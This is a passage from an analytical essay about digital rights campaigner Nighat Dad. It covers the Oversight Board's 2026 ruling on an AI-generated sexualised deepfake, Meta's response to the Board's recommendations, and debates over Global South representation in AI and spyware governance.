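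It also opposed a special rule for conservative countries, because its helpline had handled cases of Pakistani women living in Italy or Britain who were victims of honour killings.

DRF's most debatable proposal was that platforms stop distributing a reported post until someone has reviewed it. This would help a woman whose family hasn't yet seen a deepfake of her. It would also let anyone temporarily suppress a post by reporting it as a deepfake, and the women DRF represents would be obvious targets.

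The Board ruled on 23 June 2026 that Meta had to remove the video. It agreed with DRF that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default and that age limits don't stop the harm. It still preferred its 2024 recommendation, but now asked Meta to take a narrower step "at the very least" and treat signs of AI-generated sexualised impersonation of a real person as evidence of missing consent. It also wanted users to be able to name trusted friends or relatives who could report such images for them, and reporting forms worldwide to have a separate category for these fakes.

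Meta agreed to take down the video, as it was required to. Its response to the recommendations, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), last updated on 22 September, lists all three as "assessing feasibility". That label overstates Meta's openness to the first, since Meta also says it doesn't believe the proposed signal is "operationally feasible". Meta objects that some people willingly share AI images of themselves, and that removing these would be disproportionate when it could hide them from minors instead.

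That objection has some force against the 2024 proposal, which covered AI-generated sexual images in general. It is weaker against the 2026 one, which applies only when the context suggests that somebody is impersonating a real person. Meta's worry about friends and relatives is more serious, because Meta would have to check that they had the woman's permission and weren't making false claims about pictures she had chosen to share. The Board's proposal to let women name these people in advance would solve much of this problem for those who still have an account. It wouldn't have helped the woman in the video unless she had named someone before closing her account.

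### Working inside a body that Meta funds

This record bears on the obvious objection that Dad criticises platforms while sitting on a board that one of them funds. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and whose interview Skoll published beside Dad's, takes no money from social media companies and calls it "a poison chalice". He was explaining his own organisation's policy and didn't mention Dad or the Board, but the worry applies to her too.

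In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board defends itself by saying that its money sits in an irrevocable trust, its members serve fixed terms, and Meta can't take back funding it has committed over a ruling it dislikes. These safeguards do protect individual decisions, but they don't oblige Meta to commit more money later. The Board also admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

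Dad criticizes Meta publicly even though she sits on its Oversight Board. She told legislators that the company was cutting back on enforcement and failing women in South Asia. Serving on the Board could still lead her to overrate what it can do. At the same session she praised platforms with oversight mechanisms that had "actually improved their policies", and in 2023 she named greater transparency from Meta as one of the things she was proudest of.

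The Board says that Meta has implemented 75 percent of its more than 300 recommendations, but that figure gives a small clarification the same weight as a change that would get fakes removed. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* shows that the company's label "complete" also covers partial implementation, and that in May 2026 it refused to create a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. The Board's intervention led to the removal of the two sexual deepfake posts that Meta had left up. After two years, however, it had not persuaded Meta to make the change to the consent rule that would have helped women whose cases the Board never hears.

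In 2022, Dad asked whether a platform's safeguards would survive a new owner. Meta has since cut back its enforcement without changing owners, and its Oversight Board could not prevent it.

Dad's two roles also create a conflict of interest, separate from any involving Meta's money. In its June 2026 ruling, the Board quoted the comment from DRF, which Dad directs, without disclosing that she is a Board member or whether she took part in the case. This doesn't mean that DRF got special treatment. The Board received 13 comments, and *Consent at the Centre*, by the human rights group WITNESS, reports that the ruling also reflected WITNESS's recommendations. But the Board asks Meta to be open about how it makes decisions, and the Board could have disclosed Dad's connection in a sentence.

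## Who gets to write the rules for AI

Dad's third argument is that a few countries and companies write the technology rules for everyone else. She made it most fully in a 2025 interview about European internet law, Dachwitz's *How activists want to bring Global Majority perspectives into EU tech policy*. She says many people from the global majority are tired of sharing their views "only to feel like guests: heard, but not truly included". In her account, they give their input and then step aside, unsure whether anyone will act on it.

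Dad explained why DRF and several other organisations wanted to open a "Global Majority House" in Brussels. European law affects Pakistan in two ways. A platform that has to change its systems for Europe may make the same change everywhere, which Dad welcomes, and she hopes the Digital Services Act will make platforms more transparent outside Europe too. Governments elsewhere also copy European statutes, and she is warier of this because governments in her region "use the same language to silence dissent".

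Pakistan's attempts at a privacy law support her argument. The country modelled its Personal Data Protection Bill on the EU's main privacy law, but the bill remains unimplemented years later, according to Geo News' *AI is learning women, not just images*. Dawn's *Caught in the web* reports that successive drafts left out government bodies, including one that holds most citizens' identity records and has leaked data several times. The 2023 draft did cover the government, but it also required companies to keep data inside Pakistan. Dawn concludes that the state cared more about obtaining the data than protecting it. Dad's February 2026 interview with Usama Khilji also covered this gap in the law, according to Tahaffuz's description.

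A European lawmaker thinking only about Europe has little reason to guard against that kind of copying. But a Pakistani campaigner in Brussels probably couldn't have prevented it, because the Pakistani government chose those clauses.

Victoire Rio of the non-profit WHAT TO FIX, one of Dad's partners in the project, gives a better example of what Europe loses by not listening. In Jahangir's *Advocates and Researchers Set Up "Global Majority House" in Brussels* (2024), Rio says that she and others began warning six years earlier about platforms sharing advertising revenue with people who post in Myanmar. In her view, Europe was only starting to recognise the danger by 2024 and had missed the chance to deal with it in its new platform laws. If she is right, people in Myanmar had information that European lawmakers needed. Her account does not show whether the lawmakers never heard the warning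 or heard it and disagreed.

Dad had applied the same idea to AI in her statement on joining the UN advisory body. *Nighat Dad joins UN Secretary General's advisory board on AI* (Shehzad, 2023) reports that the accompanying press release added that most countries in the global majority were still introducing AI and needed to learn about its consequences. In April 2026 the organisers of her HumanX roundtable promised a discussion of "responsibility beyond Western compliance" (HumanX, *Whose Safety?*, 2026). The organisers' wording fits her complaint that companies do what American and European regulators demand and treat everyone else as optional.

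### What outsiders know about spyware

Dad tested this argument against a real set of rules in June 2025, when she chaired a roundtable on spyware at the Internet Governance Forum. Spyware is not AI, but the discussion showed how local knowledge might change the content of a rule. Dad opened by saying that the debate about oversight "remains largely centered in the Global North", according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Day 0 Event #254 Spyware Accountability in Global South* (2025).

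Elizabeth Davies, a British official on the panel, largely agreed. She spoke for the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in February 2024 to restrain the trade in commercial hacking tools. Twenty-four other states had backed its code of practice, and Ghana was the first from the Global South. Davies admitted that the organisers' efforts "haven't been inclusive enough so far".

Britain accepts that governments may use these tools for national security and policing if there is proper oversight. Ana Gaitan, a Mexican campaigner, described how little that condition means in Mexico, where the army has spied on people investigating its own abuses, including the official who led a truth commission on 43 missing students. When victims filed criminal complaints, the authorities said they had no records of whom they had targeted. In India, the Supreme Court set up a committee to examine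 phones for Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation said that even the people who handed over their phones had not seen its report.

A rule that relies on national oversight therefore gives much less protection in Mexico than in a country whose courts can make the army produce its files. Someone who has tried to bring a case in Mexico would probably raise this during drafting. Dad's argument is most persuasive in this form because it shows a flaw in a particular rule and who would have noticed it.

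### How many countries are left out

The UN advisory body measured the exclusion in its final report of September 2024. Its co-chairs, Artigas and Manyika (2024), write that seven countries had taken part in every major AI governance effort the body sampled outside the UN, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none. Those 118 are about three fifths of the UN's members.

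The figure of seven depends a good deal on which efforts were sampled. The sample included a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other country could have taken part in every effort. The figure of 118 is more telling, but it is a count of governments, not people. China and India both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which was in the sample, so a large share of the global majority's population lived in countries whose governments had joined at least one of these efforts.

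Dad, though a member, may not share every view in the report, because it was a majority consensus and the United Nations stated that no member was expected to endorse every point. But her public statements are consistent with this finding.

Marwa Azelmat, a digital rights specialist at the Dutch organisation RNW Media, made a similar complaint to Dad's about the advisory body, calling its membership "very high level and exclusive" and wanting more grassroots leaders. In Donback's *How can the UN's new advisory body on AI help* (2024), she also asked for a working group on gender, because in bodies like this "gender slips between the lines". Dad's helpline work makes her a partial exception, but as one of 39 members she had limited influence.

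In 2026, India hosted a global AI summit that gave campaigners and academics from poorer countries more ways to take part. According to Tech Policy Press's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, this has not yet given them meaningful influence over decisions. That supports Dad's remark about guests better than the UN's count does, because attendance figures don't show whether anyone listened to the people who attended.

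### The scientific panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In its United Nations report, the advisory body proposed several new institutions, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund for AI and a network to build skills in poorer countries. Governments have since created the panel and the dialogue. The panel assesses evidence but cannot make rules. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026.

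Because the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance belongs to the UN, every member state has a seat, which removed the most obvious form of exclusion. Campaigners also got to speak. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, gave a keynote in the part of the meeting meant for governments, according to *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026).

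Santosh Sidgel, who runs a digital rights group in Nepal, was there too. In *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* (2026), he calls the meeting useful and says many people from the global majority attended. But he heard much less about conditions in developing countries than about the opportunities AI would bring, and little about Indigenous people, sexual and gender minorities or people with disabilities. The meeting was formally open to everyone, but attending meant paying for a flight to Geneva and a week in a hotel. Sidgel could attend because of support from MAP-AI, a project partly run by the Global Network Initiative, whose members include large technology companies.

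It is also unclear how much influence the seat gives. MAP-AI told the organisers that the Dialogue was designed for discussion and for voluntary, non-binding commitments by governments. Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* describes a "glaring lack of clarity" about the Dialogue's purpose. The co-chairs will write a summary, and a second meeting will take place in New York in May 2027. The summaries and the panel's reports will inform negotiations over a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, at the end of 2027.

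That review could matter more than either meeting. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) warns that governments may settle its scope through a procedural decision that hardly anyone is watching. He argues that technical standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, and that everyone else has to adapt. On 30 September, nearly three months after Geneva, Reuters reported that developing nations still wanted a bigger role (*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, Dunya News, 2026).

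One part of Dad's complaint has become outdated since 2023, because every government now has a forum where it can speak about AI. However, agreements made there don't oblige companies or other governments to do anything.

### Does a seat for Pakistan help Pakistanis?

Pakistan's government objects to being left out too. In Shanghai in July 2026, it signed the founding agreement of WAICO, an AI cooperation organisation proposed by China. Khalid (2026), in *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO*, presents this as the Global South claiming control of its digital future, with better access to computing power and a less Western approach to the rules.

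There is a good case for having governments represent their countries when rules for AI are written. Only governments can sign treaties, vote at the UN or bargain for access to chips. They also answer, at least in principle, to a whole population, whereas the heads of digital rights groups are unelected. If Dad objects to Americans and Europeans deciding for Pakistan, a Pakistani minister looks like the natural person to decide instead.

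The difficulty is how the Pakistani state uses technology. Digital Rights Monitor reports that Amnesty International found too few safeguards in Pakistan's National AI Policy of 2025, which emphasises AI-driven surveillance and data collection. Amnesty feared government overreach and discrimination as the police and health services adopt AI. Digital Rights Foundation's *DRF Submission to OHCHR* (2026), written for the UN's human rights office, cites a rating of Pakistan's civic space as "repressed".

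At the spyware roundtable, Dad described a system that lets the Pakistani authorities read messages and call logs in real time. Phone companies must make it possible to monitor at least 2 percent of their customers, or about four million people. She then said that four million people "are under surveillance at any given time". That doesn't follow, because four million is how many people the state could watch at once, and it may be watching fewer. Even so, a Pakistani delegate in Geneva is unlikely to mention the system.

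In her 2025 interview, Dad said states should regulate companies because only states have the power to do it, but she then asked "who is watching the watchers?" She wants to include campaigners, academics and activists as a balancing force. This doesn't settle who gave them the right to speak for anyone. Guterres picked Dad for the UN body, and Pakistani women had no say in it. Her claim to a place rests on what she knows, including things her government would rather leave out, which is a good reason to hear her alongside the state but a weaker reason to give her a vote.

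### Optimism and building at home

Payal Arora, an anthropologist who studies how people in poorer countries use technology, objects that the whole discussion is too gloomy. In her book *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024), she argues that pessimism about technology is a privilege the Global South doesn't have. People with good schools, doctors and courts can dwell on the dangers of a new tool because they will manage without it. A teenager with none of these may see a cheap phone and a chatbot as her best chance, and rules written by people who think mainly about harm could take it away. Dad's own account of women in the tribal areas who can't leave the house but can use TikTok is evidence for Arora's argument.

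Dad doesn't appear to have answered Arora, so any reply has to be inferred from her other work. She would probably say that abuse is one reason women lose access to phones. When a family confiscates a woman's phone after a deepfake, she loses the opportunities it gave her along with the danger. Dad's opposition to Pakistan's ban on X also shows that she doesn't think the answer to harmful technology is to have less of it.

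Some evidence on public attitudes favours caution. Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites a 2021 poll in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries, and suggests that people trust AI less when its makers ignore their priorities. But the poll predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what people think now.

Arora's objection does expose a limit in Dad's position. People call a helpline when technology has hurt them, and somebody who learned to code from a chatbot has no reason to call. A person who speaks for the global majority based on helpline calls will therefore tend to know more about technology's harms than its benefits.

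Attending meetings may also matter less than being able to build AI. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), a feature in the Pakistani newspaper the Express Tribune, compares AI with the nuclear technology that President Eisenhower offered to share in 1953, and asks whether the Global South will own AI or "merely rent it". Countries that make technology usually shape its rules. Sidgel notes that Nepal scored 0.68 out of 100 for the maturity of its AI sector in a 2025 index. Better speeches in Geneva won't raise that score. Campaigners who rely on donors may find it hard to help, because donors can fund a report or a panel in Barcelona far more easily than a decade of training engineers.

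Dad has looked for donor money herself. She told Jahangir that the Brussels project would explore funding from within the European Commission, the body it hoped to influence. In 2025 she urged Europeans to support global majority groups as other aid shrank.

The reply is again inferred from what Dad and the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) have said and done. DRF has built some local capacity. At the roundtable Dad said that groups in the North know how to investigate spyware but that the transfer of their knowledge was "happening at a very slow pace", so DRF was building a threat lab, which it opened that November. At the 2026 Mozilla Festival she called for more support for "feminist systems that already work", in DRF's paraphrase, and described a helpline that takes callers' languages into account. In July 2026 DRF also published recommendations on Pakistan's draft data governance policy.

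So a group that depends on donors can still build useful skills in Pakistan, but a lab that examines hacked devices won't give the country its own AI models. Owning the models wouldn't be enough either, because a Pakistani image generator could be used to make fake nude images of women as easily as an American one, and a surveillance system built in Lahore would still need someone to limit its use.

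### What would show that representation works

Dad told Jahangir that her Brussels coalition was united by "direct participation and meaningful representation rather than any single policy issue". That breadth helps hold a varied group together, but it makes success hard to measure, because if the aim is to take part, the coalition achieves it just by taking part, whatever rules are adopted.

Outsiders seem to have changed the rules in some cases. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, credits campaigners in Brazil with countering a weak, self-regulatory approach to AI that companies had lobbied for. It also says European groups worked together to protect human rights in the EU's AI Act, but that EU institutions took steps to weaken the safeguards after the law passed. As an alliance of campaigners, CIVICUS has an interest in crediting them. Both cases also involve people lobbying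 their own lawmakers, whereas Dad needs evidence of people from Pakistan or Myanmar changing rules made elsewhere.

Such evidence would have to start with a specific proposal that only the newcomers were making. Researchers could then compare drafts from before and after they joined, check whether the proposal is in the final text, and find out a few years later whether anyone enforced it. The Oversight Board is one discouraging case. Its members come from many regions, but Meta has still not adopted the change to its consent rule that they first recommended in 2024.

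The demands made in Geneva were mostly too broad for a test like this. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) called for an AI paradigm led by the Global South, and people could argue that almost any outcome met or failed that demand. Gupta's proposals at the spyware roundtable were much easier to check. He wanted platforms everywhere to tell users when they detect spyware on users' devices, and exporting countries to disclose which tools they sell and to whom. Davies said the Pall Mall Process would next write standards for the spyware industry and wanted help from campaigners in the Global South. If those standards include Gupta's disclosure rule, and the drafts show that it came from him or people like him, Dad will have an example of a guest who changed the rules.
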